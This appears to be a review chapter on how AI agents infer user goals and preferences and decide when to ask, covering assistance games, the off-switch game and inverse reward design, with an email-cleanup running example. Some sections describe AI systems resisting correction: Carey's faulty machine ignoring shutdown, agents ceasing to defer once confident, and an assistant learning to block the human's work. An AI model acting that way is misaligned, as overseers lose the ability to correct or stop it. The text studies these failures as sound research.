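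GPT-4o scored 44% with a tenth of the actions and 45% with all of them, so it seems to have relied on prior expectations and hardly used the evidence. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, improved from 47% to 79%. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20B improved from 67% to 97%, nearly matching a conventional program that counts how many of the steps each goal requires have been taken. GPT-OSS-20B's early lead is less impressive than it looks, because with little evidence it returned about five goals per problem, while the conventional program returned about one.

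The models had to give their scores before their explanations, which may have hurt some models' performance. GPT-OSS also produced five to ten times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, so part of the gap may come from how much each model worked through the problem before answering.

In these problems, the list of goals was complete. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested whether models can find goals that the user never stated. In its motivating example, someone asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from a checking account and triggers overdraft fees.

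To create many such cases, the researchers generated 500 planning problems in five domains. They removed between one and five goals from the robot's list and added a few false facts to the human's picture of the starting situation, so that the human expected a shorter plan than was possible. They then gave a language model both versions of the problem, the robot's incomplete list, and the plan the human had in mind, and asked it to name all of the human's goals. The plan's end state includes everything the human wants, but also by-products the human doesn't care about, and the model has to tell them apart.

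An answer counted as correct only if it named every goal and no others. With the better of two prompts, Qwen3.5-27B answered between 12% and 52% of the problems correctly, depending on the domain, and Gemma-4-26B between 4% and 31%. No model asked a question on its own, but the prompts were written to get a final answer in a set format, which gave the models little reason to ask.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions, which were answered by another language model that had been given the true goals. Gemma's score on block-stacking rose from 13% to 42% with one prompt and from 11% to 47% with the other. Qwen gained less on block-stacking, and with the first prompt its scores fell in the other four domains, including from 52% to 37% on problems about planetary rovers. One reason is that the answers led the models to add goals the human didn't have. With the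 first prompt, the share of Qwen's answers containing at least one such goal rose from 11% to 36%, and Gemma's rose from 17% to 33%.

The simulated human was also a poor substitute for a real one. Sometimes it listed the missing goals, which left nothing to infer. At other times it made false claims, such as that the list in the problem file was complete. The study therefore shows that a model can misuse answers, but it is weak evidence of how much a real user's answers would help.

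### When the true goal is not on the list

Suppose the woman with the inbox is really preparing her mailbox for a colleague who takes over on Monday. The agent considers only goals A, B and C, and normalising makes their probabilities add up to one even if none of them is right. If she next exports her contacts, which has a probability of 0.01 under each of the three goals, the distribution doesn't change because the likelihoods are equal, and the agent is still two-thirds sure of B.

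Before normalising, the total of the products falls to a hundredth of its previous value, which suggests that none of the candidates explains her behaviour well. Normalising hides this drop, but a system could monitor the total before that step and look for new candidates when it falls sharply. However, any unusual action will also lower the total.

New candidate goals can come from the evidence itself. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied a game in which people watch lettered blocks being stacked and guess which word the tower will spell. Their model proposes words that would complete the letters stacked so far, then uses inverse planning to discard unlikely ones. When "i" goes on top of "nk", "pink" is an obvious guess. If the next move puts "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" becomes unlikely, since someone spelling it would want the "p"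 free. The model resembled human players slightly more than an exact calculation over every possible word did, and resembled them most when it tracked only two guesses at a time. After some misleading early moves, both the model and the players held on to wrong guesses such as "atom".

In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues applied a similar idea to cooking. A robot hears a vague wish such as "I want a quick Italian dinner" and watches what the person does, while a language model proposes possible dishes and revises them after each step. In 967 simulated sessions, the robot took an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps, compared with 11 to 14 for methods that relied on words or actions alone. But its top guess was right only 57.5% of the time, hardly better than the 56.4% of a small language model that used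 only the stated preferences. Words and actions together narrowed the options to a few dishes, but the robot often needed to ask a question to choose among them. When it was allowed to ask, it asked about two questions per session, and its top guess was right at least 75% of the time.

### When the prior does not fit the person

The priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 describe email users in general. If this woman has plenty of storage and archives her old mail every January, a better prior for her might be 0.90 for A and 0.05 each for B and C. The same words and visit to the storage page would then give A a probability of 0.80 and B 0.18, so an agent using the general prior would favour the wrong goal.

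An agent can learn a more personal prior from a user's history. *PersonalAlign* (2026), which is about agents that operate apps for a user, sorts requests by how often similar ones have occurred. The user has to describe a new kind of request in full. If they have made similar requests several times, a short instruction is enough and the agent can fill in the rest. If the request is part of a firm routine, the agent may be able to infer it from the time and situation alone.

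A strong personal prior can mislead an agent when a person breaks a habit. If the woman's storage did fill up this January, the agent with the better prior would be the one to misread her goal.

### When people are less rational than the model

The choice of β can matter as much as the prior. If β is 3 instead of 0.7, then under the formula someone who wants A would open the storage page about once in 8,000 times. After that one click, the agent would give B a probability above 99.9%, even though she might have opened the page by accident or out of curiosity. CLIPS reduces this danger by considering a range of values for β. An agent that weighted 0.7 and 3 equally would give B a probability of about 80%.

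Averaging over β does not account for every way people depart from the model. Ying and colleagues noticed that their inferences could go wrong if the human stood still for a few extra turns. They also assumed that speakers describe steps from the best possible plan, but a real speaker may have a worse plan in mind or forget to mention an important step.

Replacing the formula with a language model doesn't necessarily help. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared predictions from models including GPT-4o with a large set of real human decisions, and found that the models predicted more rational choices than people actually made. But when the models inferred things about people from their choices, their inferences were close to those of human observers, who seem to overestimate each other's rationality too. A system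 can therefore agree closely with human judges, as CLIPS did, and still misread a user who clicked on the wrong page.

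## Treating an instruction as evidence about preferences

Inverse planning uses a person's words as a clue to which of several goals they have. Some alignment researchers apply the same idea to everything people tell machines, including the objectives programmers write into code. On this view, even a precise instruction is only evidence about what someone wants.

Suppose the woman with the crowded mailbox had written "Get my inbox under 50 messages." An agent that treats the number as its target might archive the plane ticket she needs tomorrow. If it instead treated the number as evidence of what she wants, it would consider why she might have chosen it. She probably wants to find things easily, and archiving the ticket would make that harder.

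Researchers represent what a person wants as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for that person. Traditional systems receive a reward function and maximise it. The methods in this section assume that only the person knows the true function, so the machine has to estimate it.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the standard model, which most researchers now call an assistance game. The model builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's reward function by watching them act. The older method has two drawbacks. First, the machine may adopt the person's reward function as its own, so a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning may learn to get coffee for itself instead of helping them get it. Second, someone who makes coffee as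 efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they never explain the steps or show where the spare coffee is.

In an assistance game, a human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The game has eight parts:

| Part | Symbol | In the inbox example |
|---|---|---|
| World states | S | Every condition the mailbox could be in |
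| Human's actions | Aᴴ | Writing, clicking, approving, stopping the agent |
| Machine's actions | Aᴿ | Archiving, deleting, unsubscribing, asking |
| Transitions | T | How likely the actions are to lead to each new state |
| Reward parameters | Θ | A, B or C; only the woman knows the true one, θ |
| Reward function | R | How good each step is for her, given θ |
| Starting distribution | P₀ | The mailbox at the start and the priors 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 |
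| Discount factor | γ | How much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one |

The best pair of strategies maximises the expected total reward:

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

The machine can get a higher reward for the person once it knows more about θ, so people and machines have a reason to teach and ask even though the formula includes no bonus for either.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a human and a robot making paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that sees two paperclips and knows nothing else about her would expect a stronger preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If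 she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, which is 0.04 less, but the robot can infer that she values both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more.

In the same way, a user might take the trouble to explain a request because the explanation will improve everything the agent does afterwards.

### A small off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and give a human the chance to stop it.

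Suppose the email agent plans to delete the woman's largest attachments. After her request and her visit to the storage page, it gives B, freeing storage, a probability of two thirds. Say that deleting the attachments is worth 9 to her if she wants B and −12 if she wants A or C, and that doing nothing is worth 0. The agent's options have these expected values:

- **Delete at once:** 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 12 = 2
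- **Do nothing:** 0
- **Propose the deletion and wait:** 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth the most because she will allow the deletion if it helps her and stop it if it doesn't. The agent gains by deferring even though it thinks she probably wants the deletion. A question such as "Do you need more storage?" would also help, because the agent would learn about θ before it did anything permanent. This version ignores the time a question would take her and the annoyance it would cause.

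Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. The result depends on the robot treating the human's choice as information. If the email agent treated her "stop" as a random event with a probability of one half, like a power cut, waiting would be worth only 1, and deleting at once would be better.

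The value of waiting also depends on how often she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the advantage disappears when e reaches 40%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

### Inverse reward design

Programmers make mistakes about objectives too, often because they are thinking of only a few situations. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest that a machine should treat the reward function in its code as a clue to the one its designer meant. A designer usually picks a function that works well in the setting they have in mind, so the machine should ask which true preferences would have made this a sensible choice there. The formula, slightly simplified, is:

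P(r | r̃, M) ∝ P(r) × exp(β V(r̃, r, M)) / Z(r)

Here r is a possible true reward function, r̃ is the one the designer wrote, and M is the setting they wrote it for. V is how good the behaviour that r̃ would produce in M is according to r. As in inverse planning, β describes how reliably the designer chooses well. Z(r) is the sum of the same exponential over all the functions the designer could have written.

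In the main example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. The robot later encounters lava, and a literal reading of its reward function gives it no reason to avoid it. But a function with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in Alice's tests. Her choice of function is therefore no evidence of how she values lava, and the robot should remain uncertain about that.

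The robot then plans cautiously by sampling many reward functions that fit the evidence and choosing the route that does best under the worst of them. In simulations, it mostly avoided lava, even when it had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings. It had more trouble when Alice's reward function used labels from a terrain classifier trained without any examples of lava. The robot then had to use the raw readings to explain behaviour planned from those labels, which made it harder to work out what it should be uncertain about.

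An email rule can fail in the same way. Suppose the woman writes "Delete anything from senders I've never replied to" when all such mail is advertising. A month later, a hospital emails her an appointment letter. She would have written the same rule whether or not she cared about hospital letters, so the rule gives the agent no evidence about whether she does. Say the agent starts out 99% sure that she wouldn't mind losing the letter, and that deleting it is worth 1 if she wouldn't mind and −20 if she would. Deletion is worth 0.79 on average, so an agent that maximises the average would delete the letter. An agent that plans for the worst case would keep it because deletion could be worth −20.

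A robot this cautious will avoid anything unfamiliar, even something good like a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots will need to ask their designers follow-up questions. They also note that the method can't work well unless the robot's list of possible reward functions includes something close to the true one.

### One formula for many kinds of feedback

People also reveal what they want when they correct a machine, show it what to do, or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one formula can cover all of these:

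P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

C is the set of things the person could have done, c is what they did, and the sum covers every option c′ in C. The function ψ, called the grounding, translates each option into behaviour by the machine, because a reward function can score only behaviour, not a sentence or a button press. When an option could lead to several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

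| What the person does | What else they could have done | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one of two results | Preferred the other | The chosen result |
| Demonstrates a task | Done it any other way | The demonstrated behaviour |
| Corrects a movement | Made any other correction | The machine's plan, adjusted to fit |
| Gives an instruction | Said something else | All behaviour consistent with the words |
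| Switches the machine off | Let it continue | What it has done so far, then nothing |
| Writes a reward function | Written another | The behaviour it produces in the intended setting |

For instructions, the formula is equivalent to the Rational Speech Acts framework. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have told it to.

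The formula also shows how much an agent can learn from being stopped. Suppose the agent starts deleting attachments and the woman stops it. With the values used above and β = 0.2, the probability that she would stop it is 0.14 if she wanted storage and 0.92 if she didn't. The probability of B therefore falls from 0.67 to 0.24, and A becomes the most likely goal at 0.64. This gives the agent good reason to change its plan rather than just pause.

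A machine can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, provided each is independent of the others once the reward is known. It can also choose which kind to request. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were most useful at first, when the machine knew little, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. The main risk is that the machine might guess wrong about which options the person had in mind. If the woman didn't know that the agent could archive mail, the fact that she didn't ask for it tells the agent nothing about whether she wants it.

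### Preferences revealed by wording

People usually give instructions about what to do now, but their wording can also suggest what they would want next time. In an early study, *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people teach in their own words. They measured how positive or negative the comments were about each feature of a task, then used those measurements to estimate the teacher's reward function.

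*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a traveller who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. The wording suggests that the airline mattered more than the price, and the traveller may still prefer a cheap flight when other things are equal. An assistant that considered only which flight was chosen might conclude instead that the traveller likes expensive flights.

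To test this, Lin and colleagues paired people up for a flight-booking game. One player received preferences over eight features, such as airline and price, and described the flight they wanted to the other, who had to choose it from three options. The researchers then gave the messages to a model that considered both which flight the speaker meant and what the wording implied about their preferences. It picked the best flight from new sets of three 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% when it used only the flight and 57.8% when it used only the wording. Messages were most useful early on because people mentioned what they cared about most. Later, speakers often repeated themselves, while each new choice of flight still added information. A follow-up, *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), used GPT-4 to identify which of the eight features each message was about.

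People also phrase things differently depending on how much the listener will do alone. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked 99 people to advise tourists picking mushrooms. They could, for example, tell a tourist to pick a particular mushroom (an instruction) or say that blue mushrooms are bad (a description). People mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit only one patch, and descriptions to those who would go on to patches the adviser couldn't see.

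The researchers then tested several simulated listeners on the 2,772 messages. A literal listener earned an average reward of 0.79 in future patches. One that inferred both the adviser's preferences and how far ahead the adviser was thinking earned 0.94. That was slightly more than a listener that was given the number of patches the tourist would visit, probably because people didn't adjust their advice exactly as the theory predicted.

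An email agent can apply "I never need receipts after a month" to next year's mail because it describes the user's preference. "Archive this thread" is an instruction, and the agent should be careful about generalising from it.

### Solving larger games

Assistance games are hard to solve because the machine has to plan for everything it might learn as well as everything it might do. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presented an exact method that was exponentially faster than earlier ones and no longer required the human to be perfectly rational. But researchers continued to work with small games, usually with fewer than 20 possible goals.

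*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a simplified version of Minecraft, a human builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each block that either of them correctly places or removes earns a point, and each mistake loses one.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did badly. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the human from working so that it could do the work itself.

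AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the result and value of each move. In an assistance game, both depend on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero also trains its network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. It uses those predictions in its search.

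With a simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. The best PPO assistant built 7%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. Players were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

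These results show that large assistance games are workable, at least when the goals have a clear structure. They don't show that the approach works better than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's ratings of their answers, because Laidlaw and colleagues found no practical way to apply RLHF to the game. The researchers suggest training language models in conversations where a simulated user has a task hidden from the assistant, and another model judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and less reason to make poor work look good.

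*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who have to learn to communicate over many rounds. It gives efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best joint strategy's reward. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

### Behaviour fits many preferences

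A person's behaviour depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. Suppose the woman never unsubscribes from advertising. She may enjoy it, or she may hate it and keep putting the job off. Even complete knowledge of what she would do in every situation would fit several extreme explanations:

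- She wants nothing and acts from fixed habits.
- She wants exactly what she does, at every moment.
- She wants the opposite of what she does and always fails.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. All three explanations are close to the simplest possible, because each needs little more than a description of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account would be longer, since it would have to describe her biases and how strong they are as well. They don't prove this, partly because nobody has a precise definition of a realistic account.

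They answer that machines need "normative assumptions", assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The formula for noisily rational choice is one crude example. Language helps only if the machine also assumes something about how people's words relate to their wishes.

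In the experiments above, the researchers could check the machine's answer because they had assigned the goals. Laidlaw and colleagues gave players a blueprint, and Lin and colleagues gave them a list of preferences. Nobody can check an email agent's estimate of what its user wants in the same way.

### A wrong model of the person

The off-switch result assumes that the machine's beliefs about the reward are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which an error in those beliefs can make the machine ignore the human. A safe action is always worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. One machine in ten has a sign error in its code, so it calculates 54 where the true value is −50. A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it calculates a gain either way. This causes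 a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the highest possible reward of 2.

An ordinary off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that continuing is better than stopping. If the programmers hard-code it to obey a shutdown command, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. But this fails if the machine can avoid situations in which the switch works. If the machine instead receives a large reward for shutting down, even one without the error would shut itself down and do nothing useful.

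Carey accepts the earlier theorems but thinks their assumptions are too demanding for a safety measure, since people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. He would prefer shutdown to depend on one small part that engineers can verify. Inverse reward design offers a partial defence. A machine that treats its own code as possibly wrong might allow for a sign error, but only if its designers included that possibility.

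Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a machine can also be impossible to correct when its code is working as intended. A human and a robot are building one of two block shapes. The next block has to go at the side for shape X, but can go at the side or on top for shape Y. The robot assumes that the human acts as if working alone, and initially gives X a probability of 0.25. If the human places a block at the side, the probability rises only to 0.40, because someone building Y would do the same half the time. The robot therefore builds Y whatever the human does.

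A pragmatic robot assumes that the human is thinking about how the robot will interpret the move. Someone who wanted Y could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean X. The human can now get either shape. Earlier researchers had worried that this kind of robot would misread people who weren't trying to communicate. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more to what people do, which gives people more control. Their proof covers only games in which each goal has an action that can single it out, and pragmatic interpretation wouldn't fix Carey's sign error.

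### An agent with nothing left to learn

An agent that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference. The inbox version of the off-switch game shows how this happens. The last column gives the error rate above which the agent does better by deleting the attachments without waiting for the woman's answer.

| Probability that she wants storage | Value of deleting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate that cancels the advantage |
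|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 7.95 | 8.55 | 6.6% |
| 0.99 | 8.79 | 8.91 | 1.3% |
| 1.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0% |

An agent that is 99% sure what a person wants should ignore her click if she clicks the wrong button more than about once in 75 times. If it is completely sure, it has no reason to follow someone who ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the same for their robot. They found this unsurprising, because when a machine already knows exactly what someone wants, deferring to them can only let them make an error.

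That is a reasonable reply if the agent's confidence is justified. They add that even an agent with perfect knowledge of her preferences may lack facts that she has, such as that the attachments are evidence in a lawsuit. An agent that allows for this can still learn from her. The harder case is an agent that is confident and wrong, perhaps because her real goal was never among those it considered. More evidence could then make it surer of the wrong goal and less willing to listen. Uncertainty about the reward can't guarantee corrigibility (a machine's willingness to accept correction), so designers have reason to add a fixed rule such as "never delete without approval".

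### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to making preferences the target of alignment. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that a single numerical scale can't always represent values that are hard to compare, such as privacy and convenience. They also point out that rational choice theory covers how to pursue preferences consistently, but not which preferences are acceptable. They would align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards.

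The difference matters if the woman's mailbox belongs to her employer. She may sincerely want to delete old contracts that her colleagues will need. An agent acting only on a perfect estimate of her preferences would delete them, while a good human assistant would know that the job doesn't allow it.

One reply is that the mathematics of assistance games doesn't require θ to be a personal preference. Laidlaw and colleagues say it can be any information that defines the shared task, such as a set of tests for a program. It could therefore include the duties of an office assistant. But someone would still have to decide what those duties are, and in the model the human player already knows them. Jeon and colleagues likewise say it is an open problem how to combine several people's preferences ethically.

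An email agent needs to know which messages a company allows its staff to delete, but it still has to work out which of those the user wants deleted.

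## Deciding whether to ask, and what to ask

An agent that isn't sure what someone wants can act on its best guess, ask a question, or do nothing. Questions take up the user's time and wrong guesses can do damage, so the agent has to weigh one against the other. The usual method, taken from decision theory, is to calculate the expected value of each option and choose the one with the highest.

### Probability thresholds

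*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this method to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook mail program. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them related to calendars. Depending on the probability, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted this, or did nothing.

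If the only options are acting and doing nothing, the agent should act when the probability that the user has the goal is above

p* = loss / (loss + gain)

If the agent acts, the gain is how much better off the user is when they have the goal, and the loss is how much worse off they are when they don't. At p*, both options have the same expected value.

Suppose that permanently deleting bulky mail is worth 10 to the woman with the crowded inbox if she wants storage, and −100 if she wants something else. (The off-switch example used −12, but here some of the mail is irreplaceable.) The threshold is then 100/110, or about 91%. If she can restore deleted mail, a mistake might be worth −2 instead of −100, and the threshold falls to 2/12, or about 17%.

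If the agent can also ask, there are two thresholds. Suppose a question takes time and attention worth 1 to her, and the agent does nothing if she says no. For permanent deletion, asking is best when the probability that she wants the deletion is between 10% and 99%. For recoverable deletion, asking is best between 10% and 50%, and above 50% the agent should delete without asking.

The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. Horvitz notes that unwanted help is worse when someone is concentrating on another task, so the agent should be more certain before it acts. Someone in a hurry loses more if the agent fails to help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut let users set the values of the outcomes themselves or choose the two thresholds directly.

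Horvitz also recommended that an agent in doubt do less, but do it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. An email agent could similarly list the largest messages and let the user decide which to delete.

### The inbox decision

LookOut considered one service at a time, but an email agent has to compare several. After the woman's request and her visit to the storage page, the agent assigns a probability of 0.28 to A (a readable inbox), 0.67 to B (storage) and 0.06 to C (no more promotions). Suppose the right action is always worth 10, while wrongly archiving is worth −1, wrongly unsubscribing −5 and wrongly deleting permanently −100.

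| Action | If she wants A | If she wants B | If she wants C | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old mail | 10 | −1 | −1 | 2.1 |
| Delete bulky mail for good | −100 | 10 | −100 | −26.7 |
| Unsubscribe from promotions | −5 | −5 | 10 | −4.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent can't ask, it should archive, even though B is more than twice as likely as A. Archiving does little harm if it's wrong, but deleting has a one in three chance of destroying mail she wanted to keep. An agent therefore shouldn't always act on the most probable goal.

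The value of information is how much better the expected result becomes if the agent gets an answer before acting:

Value = Σ P(answer) × (best expected value after that answer) − (best expected value now)

If she tells the agent exactly what her goal is, it can take the right action and earn 10. Without an answer it can expect to earn 2.1, so her answer is worth 7.9, and the agent should ask if the question's burden on her is less than that. A question has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer.

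If she can restore deleted mail and the penalty for a wrong deletion is only 2, deleting is worth 6. That makes it the best action without asking, and asking is better only if its penalty is less than 4. If the penalty for asking is 1, the agent should still ask, although under the LookOut-style threshold it would go ahead at 67%. That threshold assumes the agent does nothing after a "no", but here the agent also learns from her answer what to do instead.

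These values are invented. A real agent would have to estimate them, but its estimates may not need to be very precise. Archiving is better than deleting whenever the harm from a wrong deletion is more than about 14, so an agent that estimated the harm at 50 or 500 instead of 100 would make the same choice. It mainly has to determine whether the user can get deleted mail back.

### Measuring a language model's uncertainty

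The calculation also needs probabilities. Inverse planning can supply them when the designer has a model of the user, but most agents rely on a language model, and it's harder to tell how unsure a language model is. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, groups the existing methods into four families:

- asking the model to state its confidence
- running it several times and checking whether the results agree
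- reading the probabilities it gives to the words in its answer
- training another model to predict when it will be right

Asking a model to state its confidence takes the least compute and works with any model, but the stated confidence tends to be too high. Matsnev had GPT-5.1 report its confidence at each step of shopping, household and web tasks. Its final stated confidence exceeded its success rate on every benchmark, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. The numbers may still help to rank tasks from safer to riskier, but an agent that used them in the table above would delete far too much mail.

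Repeated sampling compares what the model does across several attempts at the same request. If an email agent plans the same job ten times and archives messages in six plans but deletes them in four, the split probably reflects uncertainty about what "clean up" means. But ten plans take ten times as much computation as one, and all ten may share the same wrong assumption. Reading word probabilities takes little computation, but many companies don't release them for their best models. Training a separate predictor requires many examples already marked right or wrong.

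A single confidence score can also mislead by reflecting how many steps an attempt took. Matsnev combined the scores from every step of a household task into one average, which predicted failures quite well. Random numbers averaged the same way did about as well, because failed attempts had more steps and this type of average falls as the number of steps grows.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

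An agent may be unsure because the request is unclear or because the task is hard. Asking the user helps when the request is unclear, but she can't do much about a technical problem such as a confusing mail server. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) defines a request as ambiguous if some results would meet all its stated requirements but still be unacceptable to the user. Under this definition, ambiguity depends on the request and the user, not on the model's confidence.

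One way to tell whether doubt comes from the request itself is to write several clearer versions of it, such as "Clean up my inbox so I can find things" and "Clean up my inbox to free up storage", and run the model several times on each. If the plans agree within each version but differ between versions, the request is the source of the doubt.

Matsnev tried a method that needs only one run. Before each action, the model rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and separately rates its confidence in the action. If the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or higher, the model must ask for clarification. Matsnev prompts the model to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option or probably has an unstated preference.

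Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. For example, a request for a black leather item became one that named only the product and price. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of needed questions that it asked. Using two separate scores instead of a single confidence score raised average F1 from 0.39 to 0.68 on the household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 on the shopping tasks.

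Those gains are less impressive than they look, because half the requests were incomplete and an agent that asked every time would have an F1 of 0.67. A fairer test is how often the agent was right about whether to ask. On average, it was right on 68% of household tasks and 49% of shopping tasks, the latter no better than tossing a coin. The extra work may also distract the model. Across all the models and benchmarks, the share of tasks completed fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, and Matsnev found that the model sometimes wrote at length about whether the request was complete and then gave little thought to the action.

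The fixed cut-off of 0.5 is another weakness. Matsnev found that 0.25 worked about as well on average and 0.75 much worse, but any fixed cut-off does not account for the stakes. An agent needs to be much surer of the request before deleting mail than before archiving it.

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, separates the two kinds of doubt by looking at the tools an agent uses. An archiving tool, for example, might require a folder to search and a minimum message age. Doubt about these values is doubt about what the user wants, and the agent uses an expected-value rule to decide which of them to ask about and when to stop asking.

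### KnowNo and a guaranteed error rate

Inaccurate probabilities can still be useful if the designers measure how inaccurate they are. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Its system, KnowNo, uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to turn a language model's scores for possible next actions into a short list. The robot acts if only one action is left on the list and asks a person for help if there are several.

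Conformal prediction needs a set of past cases in which the right answer is known. Suppose the designers of an email agent collect 500 requests and find out what each user wanted. For each request, they note the probability the model gave to the right goal. If that probability was at least 0.2 in 90% of the cases, they set the cut-off at about 0.2. The agent then keeps every goal whose probability meets the cut-off. If new requests are like the old ones, the goals it keeps will include the right one about 90% of the time, even if the model is badly overconfident.

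With a cut-off of 0.2, A and B both stay on the list for the woman's request, so the agent asks which she wants. If the model had done better on the past cases and the cut-off were 0.5, only B would remain and the agent would start deleting.

The method in *Robots That Ask For Help* also keeps the lists as short as possible on average, so the robot doesn't ask more than it has to. But the guarantee covers only how often tasks go wrong, not how badly. An agent could meet a 90% target and make all its mistakes on permanent deletions. The guarantee is also an average over all requests, so the error rate may be much higher for unusual requests or users.

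### Giving the decision to a separate agent

Another approach is to take the decision about whether to ask away from the agent that does the work. Edwards and Schuster (2026) argue in *Ask or Assume?* that current agents mostly learn to carry on without help. In their system, one part looks for missing information while another writes the code. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for coding agents, after removing important details from the problem descriptions.

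With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs. An agent with the full descriptions solved 70.8%, so *Ask or Assume?* concludes that the divided system made up nearly all of the loss from the missing details. The system also asked more questions on harder problems than on easy ones. Its gain over the single agent fits Matsnev's observation that judging the request and doing the task compete for the model's attention. But the missing details were all available in the original descriptions, whereas a real user may not have an answer ready.

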